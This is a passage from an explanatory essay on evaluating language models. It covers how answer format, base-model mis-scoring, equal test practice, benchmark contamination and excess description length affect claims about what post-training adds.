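A gain can also look large because the base model's initial score was too low. In a 2025 essay, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call Into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the base-model scores in seven papers on reinforcement learning, including the one on spurious rewards, with official scores for the same models. Most of the papers had reported lower scores than the official ones, so part of their gains came from poor testing of the base model, including failures to read its answers.

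Some of the official scores came from few-shot prompts, while the papers had tested their models zero-shot. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu concede that this comparison isn't fully fair, but they argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat a few worked examples in the prompt, which require no training. This is a reasonable minimum for a claim of new capability. A method that doesn't meet it may still be useful, because users rarely write worked examples.

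Comparing differently trained copies of a model with each other is safer than comparing them with the base model, whose score may be too low. Suppose a better prompt had raised the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.4% to 60% on MATH-500 and left the trained copies' scores unchanged. The gain from the format reward would shrink from 13.8 points to 3.2, and the gain from correct answers from 29.1 to 18.5. The copy trained on correct answers would still be 15.3 points ahead of the copy trained on format, because that comparison doesn't involve the base model's score. It also helps to give every model the same practice on the test's task before comparing them.

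### From mathematics to multiple choice

Reinforcement learning on mathematics is close to format-only training for most of MMLU, because it teaches hardly any law or biology but rewards the model for putting its answer where a program will find it. Developers often report that such training still raises scores on multiple-choice tests in other subjects, and some interpret this as a sign that reasoning transfers.

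Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, checked how much of that rise was due to format. Lyu tested four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, each a base model and a version trained by reinforcement learning, on questions from MMLU, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge, and scored the same responses twice. The first scoring used answer-reading programs copied from public code, most of which look for the answer box first. The second used a program that accepts a clearly stated answer in the box or in the text.

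The average gain was 22.5 points when scored by the public programs and 4.0 points when scored by the second program. By that measure, 82% of the 22.5-point gain came from format, with a 95% confidence interval of 77% to 87%. The base models had usually written their answers in plain text, which a program looking for a box would miss. As a check, Lyu had other language models read a sample of the responses, and this put the share due to format at 77%.

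The remaining gain of about four points could come from better reasoning or from greater skill at using the answer options, since both models still saw them.

The share of the gain due to format depends greatly on which program reads the answers. On ARC-Challenge, one trained Qwen model scored 30.6 points higher than its base model when programs read only the answer in the box. On the same responses, the gain was 1.0 point with a public program that also reads answer letters in the text. Lyu's own program measured a gain of 9.8 points, which was probably too high because it missed some of the base model's answers. With a different prompt, format accounted for only 31% of the gain on MMLU for another pair of base and trained models.

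The result also does not hold for the one larger pair with a measurable gain. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with a different recipe, format accounted for about 2% of the gain, with a confidence interval from −19% to 20%. This base model already used the box when asked, so it had little to learn about format. The difference could come from size, the training recipe or the base model, and we can't tell which from one pair.

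Lyu chose the prompts and applied some of the programs to tests that the programs' developers hadn't used them for, so the 82% is not an estimate for any published result. The same problem could still affect published results, since at least 13 of 17 multiple-choice results from recent reasoning models came from answers that software extracted from generated text.

### A gain that grew with the base model

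Other studies have measured the effect of format separately and found that it explained only a small part of the improvement. In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) trained models to write step-by-step instructions for everyday and technical goals, such as making glazed nuts or selling a share of an apartment. A judge model compared each set of instructions with a reference and failed any set with an error or omission serious enough to prevent success. Reinforcement learning raised the pass rates of three models by 10 to 13 points on 7,000 test items.

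The training rewarded correct formatting as well as passing the judge, so better formatting was an obvious possible explanation for the gains. To test this, Chang and colleagues applied the same post-training to copies of Olmo 3 7B saved at different stages of pretraining. A weak model can learn to write a numbered list about as well as a strong one, so a gain that came mainly from format should have been similar at every stage. The gain from supervised training was similar throughout, at 3.4 to 5.4 points, but the gain from reinforcement learning grew from 3.6 points after 10% of pretraining to 20.3 points at the end.

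Direct counts of formatting errors support this. The finished base version of Olmo 3 7B wrote the wrong number of steps in 2.0% of cases and passed 21.5% of the items. The post-trained version almost never wrote the wrong number and passed 29.8%. Even if all the miscounted responses failed only because of the miscount, fixing them would account for only 2.0 points of the 8.3-point gain.

These results are good evidence against format as the main cause of the gains, but they don't show that reinforcement learning taught the models new procedures. A base model with more pretraining has more knowledge to bring out, so elicitation would also produce a larger gain.

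In another experiment, the researchers restricted the training topics. They reasoned that a gain from learning the answer format should carry over to every topic, including those left out of training. The table shows the gains for Qwen3-8B in percentage points.

| Training topics | All 14 topics | Science | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10.1 | 6.9 | 9.9 |
| Science only | 9.4 | 8.4 | 7.5 |
| Food only | 5.6 | 1.9 | 8.1 |

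The training content clearly mattered, because food-only training produced about half the overall gain and did little for science. But science-only training produced almost the full gain, including large improvements in art and education, which is close to what the format explanation predicts. A general skill, such as remembering to state times and quantities, would also produce this result, so this experiment is weaker evidence than the one on pretraining.

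Style could still have inflated the scores without any formatting error, because judge models tend to favour longer answers. In a preliminary run without a reward for keeping to the reference length, Qwen3-8B wrote instructions about 50% longer and passed 67.0% of the time, compared with 48.6% in the main run, which held length steady. The gain fell from 10.1 points to 8.8 when GPT-5 judged the same responses and to 8.0 when Gemini 2.5 Pro did, so a small part of it may have been specific to the judge used in training.

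After this training, the three models' scores on GPQA, a multiple-choice test, changed by less than one point. On MMLU-Pro, which is also multiple-choice, the two Qwen models gained 1.5 and 1.0 points and the Olmo model gained 5.1. Improving the models' how-to instructions therefore brought at most a modest gain on exams, and the scores don't show why the Olmo model gained more.

### Better lists after instruction tuning

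In *ListQA*, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned models on factual recall. Their benchmark has 9,045 questions that each require a list of three to ten facts, such as the awards that a film won. The questions have no answer options that a model could exploit. They scored answer quality with F1, which combines the share of listed items that are correct with the share of correct items that the model lists. They separately scored whether the list had the required structure.

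| Model | F1, base | F1, tuned | F1, tuned with extended reasoning | Perfect format, base | Perfect format, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 9.1 | 16.0 | 18.7 | 43.6 | 53.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 4.9 | 8.3 | 11.4 | 37.7 | 55.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 8.6 | 13.4 | 18.2 | 42.5 | 49.8 |

Answer quality rose by 56% to 76% in relative terms. The main format score barely changed for the larger Qwen model (52.0 to 51.7) and rose modestly for the smaller one (55.9 to 62.0). The share of responses with no formatting errors, a stricter measure, rose for all three models, so the tuned models had learned some format too.

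Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran included five worked examples in the base models' prompts and none in the tuned models' prompts, because a base model without examples might fail to produce a list at all. They conclude that the comparison isolates the effect of training, which is too strong when the prompts differ. Still, the examples should have helped the base models with format, so the difference in prompts probably doesn't explain why the tuned models scored higher.

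Format can also affect F1 here, because software has to find the list items before the judge can grade them. The base version of Gemma gave no list in 13.9% of its responses, compared with 2.0% after tuning. If the responses without lists had scored as well as the rest, F1 would have been about 10.6 for the base model and 16.3 for the tuned model. Missing lists therefore don't explain 5.7 points of the 6.9-point gain. For Qwen 3.5 9B, they explain none of the gain, because they became slightly more common after tuning.

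F1 can rise without the model recalling more facts. Suppose the right answer has four items, and a model lists eight, of which two are right. Its F1 is 33%. If it leaves out four of the wrong items, its F1 rises to 50%, although it still names the same two correct items. Something like this may have happened with Gemma, since tuning raised the share of responses with fewer than three items from 3.6% to 29.0%. Leaving out false items makes the answers better for users, but it doesn't mean the model knows more about films.

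Extended reasoning raised F1 by another 2.7 to 4.8 points without changing the models' weights, so the tuned models had been giving worse answers than their knowledge allowed. The base models probably had too. Instruction tuning may have worked the same way, by helping the models recall facts from pretraining. Distinguishing this recall from new learning requires other evidence, such as measurements of how much information the training added to the models.

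## Comparisons after every model has had the same test preparation

Training a model on the answer format alone shows how much learning the format can raise its score. Researchers can also give every model the same practice at the test's task and then compare scores. A model's lead should disappear if it came only from more practice, but not if the model knows more.

Some models start with more practice than others because many developers now train models on test tasks, and some begin before post-training. Unlike contamination, this training doesn't require any of the test's own questions.

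### Older and newer base models

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) is the main study of models given the same test preparation. It compares 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, divided into those trained before and after November 2023. Around then, developers began to report training practices that resemble the tests. The developers of Qwen and OLMo 1.7 put instruction data into pretraining, and those of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their training data mixture partly by its effect on benchmark scores.

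Newer models have often had more training of every kind, so the researchers compared models at equal pretraining compute. They estimated compute (C) as 6 × parameters × training tokens and fitted this equation:

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − log C₀) + θN

Here r is the score from guessing, and C₀ is the compute at which models start to do better than guessing. Above C₀, accuracy rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute, at a rate α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute. This lead was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

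The researchers then trained every model on the same practice material for three passes. For MMLU they used the auxiliary training set distributed with the benchmark, about 100,000 questions (30 million tokens) from other multiple-choice tests. For GSM8K they used about 600,000 other mathematics problems (200 million tokens). The older models gained much more than the newer ones, and some that had scored at chance improved by more than ten points. On both tests, the gap between newer and older models shrank to about half a point and was no longer statistically significant.

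The training settings might have favoured the older models. To check, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trained each newer model at five learning rates and took its best MMLU score, while keeping the original rates for the older models. The newer models went from half a point behind to half a point ahead.

They also checked whether practice could create such a lead. They gave one copy of each older model a single pass through the practice material. The practised copies led the unpractised ones by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' lead. After further practice for both groups, each gap fell to 0.6 points. This is good evidence that the method can remove an advantage that comes from practice.

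The table shows the size of each gap in percentage points. MATH Level 5 is a set of hard competition problems.

| Models compared | Test | Gap before equal practice | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer and older base models | MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| Newer and older base models | GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Newer and older base models | MMLU-Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Newer and older base models | MATH Level 5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
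| Older models with and without extra practice | MMLU | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| Older models with and without extra practice | GSM8K | 22.3 | 0.6 |
| Newer and older instruction-tuned and chat models | MMLU | 6.3 | 0.1 |
| Newer and older instruction-tuned and chat models | GSM8K | 15.4 | 2.7 |

Even after equal practice, the newer models kept a statistically significant lead on MMLU-Pro and MATH Level 5. The practice material may have prepared models poorly for MMLU-Pro, since most of its multiple-choice questions had four options and MMLU-Pro's have ten. When the researchers cut MMLU-Pro to four options per question, the lead fell from 4.9 points to 1.6 and was no longer significant. But the newer models might also be better at these harder questions.

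Language models kept improving after 2023 in ways that a comparison at constant compute leaves out. Models trained with more compute still scored higher after practice, and developers of newer models got the same performance from smaller models. Llama 3 8B roughly matches Llama 2 70B, which took a similar amount of compute to train but costs much more to run.

### The same questions with and without letters

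Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested whether the newer models led on MMLU because they had memorised its questions. They used ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, which testers usually score by cloze, with no answer options listed. With cloze scoring, newer and older models differed by only 0.1 points on ARC-Challenge and 1.2 on HellaSwag. When the researchers listed the same answers as lettered options, the newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. After all the models had the same practice, the gaps were 1.4 and 0.9 points and not statistically significant.

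The researchers also found this pattern when they made the opposite change to MMLU, switching it from letters to cloze scoring. In this comparison, the newer models led by 6.8 points with letters and 0.8 points with cloze scoring.

The results fit a difference in multiple-choice skill much better than they fit newer models having memorised the questions and answers. Memorisation should have made the correct answer text more probable to the newer models, so they should have led under cloze scoring as well. Practice on other questions also shouldn't have let the older models catch up. A model could have memorised a published question together with its answer letter, which might help only in the lettered version, but that doesn't explain the HellaSwag results well because HellaSwag's usual form has no letters.

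Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that the newer models score higher on MMLU largely because they are better at answering multiple-choice questions, not necessarily because they know more. This conclusion depends on cloze scores rising when a model knows more. Cloze scoring did badly on hard mathematics problems in Chandak and colleagues' comparison. But it is probably a better measure for MMLU's many factual questions, and cloze scores did rise with compute. The evidence for the conclusion is therefore good for factual knowledge but weaker for reasoning.

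Multiple-choice skill could mean following the answer format or guessing from clues in the options, and this experiment can't separate the two. Testing the older and newer models on the options without the questions would help.

These results also show that few-shot prompts don't fully make up for a lack of test preparation. Every MMLU question came with five worked examples, yet the older models still trailed the newer ones until they had trained on many thousands of practice questions. The older models needed roughly 10²² operations of pretraining compute to beat chance on MMLU before this training, and about a twentieth as much after training on 64,000 questions. Some of the smaller models had therefore probably learned part of the material but couldn't pick the right letter, even with examples in the prompt. So even when both models get worked examples, a gain may still come from learning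 the format.

### Assistants and their base models

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated the comparison with 36 instruction-tuned and chat models. As the table shows, the newer models led by 6.3 points on MMLU, and giving every model the same practice removed nearly all of that lead. The researchers suggest that developers in early 2023 tuned chat models mainly to please users, while later developers also tried to raise benchmark scores.

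This is evidence that test-task training explains most of the MMLU gap between older and newer assistants. It doesn't show which stage of training provided the practice, because the newer assistants came from newer base models, which already had a 7.3-point lead. To isolate the effect of post-training, researchers have to compare each assistant with its own base model.

In a follow-up study, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested 61 models on 24 benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. To give every model the same preparation, they trained a separate copy of it on each benchmark's own training questions before testing it on that benchmark. They describe the result as a measure of a model's potential rather than its performance as released.

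Giving every model the same practice made the benchmarks rank models much more similarly. The researchers measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. On average, τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76, which means that two benchmarks ranked about 88% of model pairs in the same order, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. A single factor explained 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%.

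This agreement is useful to a developer choosing a model to adapt, but it doesn't prove that the adjusted scores measure knowledge. A model could do better on all 24 benchmarks because it learns unusually well from practice questions. Zhang and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation. Before any practice, they measured how well each base model predicted new text from Wikipedia and two other sites. This ranking agreed well with the models' ranking after practice (τ = 0.78), so practice seems to have brought out differences that already existed. For instruction-tuned models the agreement was only 0.51, probably because tuning makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text.

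The 61 models include 24 assistants whose base models Zhang and colleagues also tested. In their published rankings for Natural Questions Open, a test of factual recall with no answer options, equal practice reduced the average distance between a base model and its assistant from about 12 places to fewer than five. Qwen2.5-14B ranked 2nd and its assistant 24th before practice, and the two ranked 3rd and 4th afterward. Yi-6B ranked 8th and its assistant 41st before practice, and the two ranked 19th and 21st afterward.

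Before test preparation, the base models' lead over the assistants looked like a large alignment tax on factual recall. Most of that lead disappeared once both models in each pair had learned the test's answer format, so the assistants still had most of the knowledge they seemed to have lost. The base model still ranked higher in 22 of the 24 pairs, which may mean that post-training caused some forgetting, or that assistants benefit less from this kind of practice. These results show no sign that post-training added factual knowledge.

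These are ranks on a single benchmark, and ranks don't show how many points separated the models. Zhang and colleagues also adjusted the published order within the margins of error to bring it closer to the order on ARC-Challenge, so a difference of one or two places is meaningless.

### Practice on the test's own questions

Results after equal practice can depend heavily on the practice material, so a researcher could change the outcome of a comparison by choosing different practice questions. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) trained copies of one small mathematics model, each on 1,000 examples from one of four data sets. The copies' scores on MATH-500 differed by more than 16 points.

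Wang and Heckel propose a method that needs almost no practice material. They first train a model by reinforcement learning on one question with a known answer, which teaches it what kind of response the test requires. They then train it on the benchmark's own questions without showing it the answers. The model answers each question 32 times, and they reward the responses that match its most common answer.

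They used this method to compare the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions that other researchers had trained to reason. In the original papers, the trained versions scored 27 points higher on average. After every model had the same practice, this lead almost disappeared. One exception, a model that DeepSeek had trained on the output of a much stronger reasoning model, stayed ahead on all the mathematics tests. Learning from a stronger model therefore seems to have added something that the base model could not gain from practice.

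The 27-point lead was probably overstated from the start, because the original papers didn't all test their models in the same way. One Llama base model reportedly scored 0.6% on MATH-500 and reached 40.5% after practice. The 0.6% almost certainly reflects a failure to give readable answers.

The models train on the test's own questions but never see the answers. When Wang and Heckel trained models on half of the MATH-500 questions and tested them on the other half, the models scored nearly the same on both halves. Rewarding a model's most common answer can make it give that answer more reliably, but provides no outside information about whether the answer is right. A gain from this training is therefore good evidence of elicitation.

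Even so, the method cannot remove the effect of contamination. *Reasoning or Memorization?* reports strong signs that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's training data included MATH-500. If a base model has memorised some of the answers, practice on the same questions may help it recall those answers. It could then score as high as a trained model that reasons better.

The method can also fail badly. On a test of diagnosis from hospital records, Wang and Heckel skipped the first step for one small model and rewarded only the most common answer. The model then diagnosed appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses and scored 25%. Practice with both steps helped other models considerably. For example, MedGemma-3-4B-it, a medical model that had already been instruction-tuned, rose from 69.4% to 86%. Post-trained models can therefore also score well below their ability on an unfamiliar task.

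### Whether equal practice is a fair comparison

The older models are unlikely to have caught up on MMLU by learning new facts from the practice questions. If they had, the original gap would have been a real difference in knowledge. Three passes through the auxiliary questions amount to about 90 million tokens, less than 0.01% of Llama 2's pretraining data. Wang and Heckel describe the material as mostly reading comprehension, where the answer is in an accompanying passage. Judging by the cloze scores, there was also little difference in knowledge to begin with.

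The objection is stronger for GSM8K. Working through 600,000 mathematics problems could plausibly teach a model some mathematics, and because GSM8K isn't multiple-choice, researchers can't check for this by removing the answer options. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues have shown that this practice is enough to produce a lead like the newer models', but not that it taught only the form of the answer.

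Equal practice could also hide a real difference between models. A student who taught themselves algebra will lose their lead if everyone else then takes an algebra course. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues acknowledge that their causal argument requires the benefit of practice to level off, so that models with earlier practice end up with no more benefit from it than the others. The treatment-and-control experiment supports this assumption. Equal practice also doesn't remove every difference, since models with more compute stayed ahead on MMLU and GSM8K, and so did DeepSeek's model on the mathematics tests.

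A gap that isn't statistically significant may still be real. In a more detailed causal analysis, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimated how much of the newer models' lead did not come from practice. The estimate for MMLU was −0.4 points with a standard error of 0.9, which rules out a lead of more than about 1.5 points. For GSM8K it was 0.0 with a standard error of 3.2, so the newer models could still be as much as six points better.

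Some people would also count skill at the task as part of the capability. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare test-task training, which they don't regard as wrongdoing, to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where athletes used to thin air had an advantage. The organisers let everyone train at altitude instead of banning it.

Whether to adjust for test preparation depends on the task. Hardly anyone needs a model that is good at choosing between A, B, C and D, so it makes sense to adjust for that skill when measuring what a model knows about law. But solving word problems step by step is close to the ability GSM8K is meant to measure, so removing the benefit of practice may also remove part of that ability from the score. Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting scores with and without the adjustment, since a user who won't retrain a model cares how it performs as released.

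### From practice questions to leaked ones

*Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater* (2023) shows how much more a model gains from contamination than from practice. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues gave small language models further training on material progressively closer to the test. The table shows the models' five-shot MMLU scores in per cent.

| Further training on | OpenLLaMA 3B | Llama 2 7B | phi-1.5 |
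|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26.5 | 43.0 | 42.9 |
| MMLU's auxiliary questions | 43.1 | 51.6 | 46.1 |
| Training questions for every benchmark in the study | 44.9 | 52.2 | 45.2 |
| The same, with the wording of the test prompts | 48.3 | 56.0 | 46.8 |
| All of these and the test questions themselves | 87.3 | 96.3 | 75.1 |

OpenLLaMA started close to the 25% expected from guessing and gained 17 points from training on related questions. Adding the test questions raised its score 39 points above what it reached with the closest preparation that looked legitimate. Human test-takers also gain more from practising on the identical form, but the difference is much smaller. The 3-billion-parameter model then outscored LLaMA-65B, which scored 64.5%, but this doesn't show that it knew more law or medicine.

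Zhou and colleagues also gave the models a Chinese reading test before and after practice on the auxiliary questions, which were in English. OpenLLaMA's score rose from 24.8% to 49.4%, and Llama 2's rose from 37.7% to 78.1%. The models can't have learned much Chinese from English questions, so better use of the answer options is a much more likely explanation.

The same training produced what looks like a large alignment tax. On CoQA, a reading test with free-form answers, OpenLLaMA fell from 55.0% to 0.6%, probably because it had learned to give multiple-choice answers everywhere. It scored 54.7% when the researchers also included the training questions for the other benchmarks, including CoQA's.

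Practice and contamination can be hard to tell apart, because training data may include a test problem in different words. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched a sample of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all of its post-training data for such rewordings. They found at least one for every problem in the programming benchmark MBPP and for 76% of the problems in another, CodeForces. None of the standard filters they tried removed more than 6.5% of the reworded problems, since most filters look for matching strings of text.

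Spiesberger and colleagues then trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the problems in MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. Scores rose by about 20 points both on that half and on the half the model had not seen. On TrueDetective, a set of detective puzzles, scores did not change. They call this shallow generalisation, because the model learned something useful for MuSR that didn't carry over to a similar test.

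However, Olmo 3 scored only slightly above chance on TrueDetective, so that test may have been too hard to show an improvement. The training examples also included reasoning written by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, which could have helped on both halves of MuSR. Still, the experiment suggests a limit to the common safeguard of writing new questions in the style of an old benchmark. These questions protect against memorised answers, but training on similar material can still give a model an advantage on them, so a different test of the same subject is a stronger check.

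Rewriting contaminated questions is not a reliable safeguard. In *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) deliberately contaminated ten models with five benchmarks, including MMLU, then tried 20 ways of rewriting the questions, such as changing the wording, translating them or adding wrong options. A good rewrite should give the contaminated model no advantage, and an uncontaminated model should get the same questions right as before. No method did both well, and none resisted contamination significantly better than the original questions on all five benchmarks. Writing new questions is safer but expensive. The 448 questions in GPQA cost more than $120,000.

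### Base models that recite the test

A base model can be far from a clean starting point for measuring the effects of post-training, though researchers often treat it as one. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026), Qin, Xie and colleagues gave four public base models a few solved examples and a test question, then let each model keep writing after it had answered. Some wrote out other questions from the same test, with the options and correct answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered the first question of an MMLU algebra test and then produced the next three in order.

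The researchers counted a test question as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question, its options and its correct answer, apart from differences in capitals and spacing. The prompt could not contain any of this text. The table shows the percentage of each test that leaked, followed by each model's average score on 20 benchmarks.

| | ERNIE-5.5-Flash | MiMo-V2.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview |
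|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 6.9 | 0.5 | Under 0.1 | Under 0.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 85.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPQA | 34.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GSM8K | 80.1 | 4.4 | 0.8 | 5.1 |
| HumanEval | 96.3 | 73.8 | 9.1 | 6.7 |
| Average score | 85.2 | 80.0 | 78.0 | 79.9 |
| Average with leaked questions marked wrong | 68.6 | 75.0 | 76.5 | 78.6 |

Reproducing a test question word for word is much stronger evidence of contamination than an unusually high score, because a model is very unlikely to produce a long question, four options and the right answer exactly unless it has trained on them. In one case ERNIE reproduced a spelling mistake from the original. Reproduction is weaker evidence for WinoGrande, another of the 20 benchmarks, because its questions come in nearly identical pairs and a model can often work out one from the other. All four models reproduced 13–14% of WinoGrande.

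Marking every leaked question wrong moves ERNIE from first place to last. But this adjustment gives only a lower limit on what the model can do, because ERNIE might have answered many of those questions correctly without the leak. Its score on OpenBookQA falls from 98.6% to 14.2%, but only 14.6% of the questions had not leaked, so it got about 97% of those right. On GSM8K, the same calculation gives about 86% on questions that had not leaked and 92% on those that had. The leak may therefore have raised scores much less than the adjustment suggests. It may also have raised them more than these comparisons imply, since a model may have memorised questions that it didn't write out.

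Contamination in the base model can bias a before-and-after comparison in either direction. Suppose a base model has memorised 40% of a four-option test. It knows the answers to 60% of the remaining questions and guesses on the others, so it scores 82%. If post-training raises the share it knows from 60% to 70%, the score rises by only 4.5 points, compared with 7.5 on a clean test. If post-training instead makes the model forget half of the memorised answers and changes nothing else, the score falls to 76%, which would look like a six-point alignment tax.

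Post-training can also make contamination look like new ability. A base model that has memorised the answers but gives them in an unreadable format will score poorly, and its score will jump once it learns the right format. Giving every model the same practice doesn't solve this, because the memorised answers remain.

How much this matters depends on the model and the test. The probe found almost no leaked MMLU questions in three of the four models, so it gives little reason to distrust their MMLU scores as a baseline. ERNIE's OpenBookQA score is useless as a baseline. Qin and colleagues point out that a result of zero doesn't prove the data is clean, because the probe finds only what a model recites.

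Leaks can also enter during post-training and inflate only the later score. On Terminal-Bench, a test of agents that carry out computer tasks, Qin and colleagues looked for cases where a model's output included a grading rule it had never been given. An automatic judge flagged such cases in 9 of 63 tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. Studies of what post-training adds should therefore check both the base model and the assistant, because finding no leak in the base model doesn't rule one out in the assistant.

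## Measurements of what training added inside the model

Researchers can judge from the outside whether a gain looks like new knowledge by changing the test or the training data. They have also tried to measure how much information training added to the model. If the model already contains the knowledge being tested, a few examples should be enough to teach it what kind of answers the test requires. Otherwise, training has to add the knowledge itself, which takes far more information.

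### Counting the bits a model absorbs

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, turned this idea into a formula. It uses the model's loss on a question, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right answer. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 25% has a loss of 1.386 nats, or 2 bits (one bit is 0.693 nats). Excess description length (EDL) is then

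EDL = sum over training examples of (loss just before training on the example − final test loss)

The sum covers only the model's first pass through the examples. The final test loss is the finished model's average loss on new questions of the same kind.

Donoway and colleagues explain the formula with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a base model and the same list of questions. Only Alice has the answers. She sends them one at a time, in a code that uses fewer bits for answers the model gives a higher probability. After each answer, both train their copies on it, so Bob ends up with the same trained model as Alice. Some of the bits she sent would still be needed for new questions, because even the trained model can't predict every answer. The rest are information the model has learned and can use on new questions.

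Suppose a model trains on 1,000 four-option questions. At first it spreads its probability evenly over the options, for a loss of 1.386 nats, and by the end its loss is 0.5. If the loss drops to 0.5 after 20 questions, it exceeds its final value by 0.886 nats on each of those 20 and by nothing afterwards, for a total of 17.7 nats, or about 26 bits. If the loss instead falls steadily over all 1,000 questions, the average excess is 0.443 nats and the total is about 640 bits. The two finished models are equally good, so comparing scores before and after training couldn't tell them apart. But the second model absorbed about 25 times as much information, which suggests that it had much more to learn.

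A few examples can be enough because a model may already have the ability and need only an indication of which task is intended. Donoway and colleagues point out that "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all reasonable replies to "What is 2 + 2?". One solved example shows which kind of reply is wanted, and the model can then give that kind of reply for every other sum.

Memorised training answers don't count towards EDL unless they help with new questions. If the answers are random, a model may memorise them all, but its loss on new questions won't fall, so its EDL will be about zero.

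### Format as an early burst

A model also absorbs information when it learns an answer format, which can hide what happens to its knowledge. Suppose the untrained model in the example puts only 1% of its probability on the four answer letters and the rest on other continuations. Its initial loss is then 5.99 nats instead of 1.386. If it learns to reply with a letter over the first 20 questions, with the loss falling steadily, the format alone adds about 66 bits, which is more than the 26 bits needed to elicit the knowledge it already had.

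The burst is short because once the model always replies with a letter, further examples teach it nothing more about the format. The format accounts for 3.3 bits per question in a run of 20 questions, but less than 0.07 in a run of 1,000, where steady learning of the subject would account for 0.64. A measurement may therefore reflect mostly format when the training set is small and mostly knowledge when it is large.

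Donoway and colleagues recommend counting the loss only on the part of the response that contains the answer, or teaching the model the format beforehand. When the answers are letters, the researcher would also have to rescale the four probabilities to add up to 100%. In the example, this would bring the initial loss back to 1.386 nats and remove the burst.

Another problem is harder to remove, because EDL depends on the training procedure as well as the model. If a lower learning rate made the loss drop after 200 questions instead of 20, the total would rise from 26 bits to 256, although the model's initial knowledge was the same. Comparisons are therefore fair only when the procedure stays the same.

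EDL also measures improvement in prediction, whatever its source. Chandak and colleagues' classifier, which learned to pick MMLU-Pro answers without seeing the questions, would have a positive EDL because it learned clues that worked on new items. A large EDL on a multiple-choice test can therefore come from learning to exploit the options.

### Elicitation and teaching in experiments

*Bits That Count* (2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, measured EDL on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and instruction following. Fine-tuning needed orders of magnitude less information when a model already had the relevant ability than when it had to learn it. In many cases, a few bits from a single example brought out a large part of the model's best performance.

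Donoway and colleagues summarise experiments of this kind on Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion. In elicitation, the information the model absorbed per token fell steadily as the data set grew, because later examples added little. In teaching, the amount per token rose at first, since a model may need to see several parts of a skill before any of them helps it answer new questions.

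In the most convincing experiment, the researchers took a task that a model would normally have had to learn and first taught the model a skill the task required, such as multiplication written with the usual operator. The model then learned the task in the pattern typical of elicitation, and the information thresholds fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. Because the researchers had taught the model the skill themselves, they knew that the later training was bringing out something it already had.

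These experiments cover only fine-tuning on particular tasks, so they don't measure what a company's whole post-training adds to a base model. Donoway and colleagues have not yet extended the theory to reinforcement learning or preference training. Researchers could apply the method to instruction tuning, but the result would depend on which questions they used to calculate the test loss. For example, instruction data might teach a model a great deal about writing emails but nothing about law.

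### Training a handful of parameters

Another way to limit what a model can learn is to let training change only a few of its parameters. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS, 2025) tested this with randomly chosen parameters. Training 10 to 100 of them recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters, still a tiny fraction of a model with billions.

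So few parameters can't hold much subject matter. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimated that language models store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At that rate, 100 parameters hold 200 bits, enough to record the correct letters for 100 four-option questions, or less than 1% of MMLU. The estimate comes from models that stored facts across all their parameters, so it may not apply exactly to a few parameters inside a large trained model. But it would have to be too low by a very large factor for 100 parameters to hold the contents of a law course.

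*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to reinforcement learning. The method adds fixed random patterns to a model's existing weights and trains only the numbers that set the strength of each pattern. With 13 such numbers, which could hold at most 208 bits (26 bytes), an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters reached 91% on the arithmetic problems in GSM8K.

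It is unclear how much of that 91% was a gain, because the paper gives two scores for the untrained model. The text says 76%, which is also the score the main results table lists for the smaller 3-billion-parameter model. The table gives the untrained model 88.2%, a figure taken from another paper. The gain from 13 parameters was therefore either about 15 points or about 3. The harder tests in the table leave more room for improvement.

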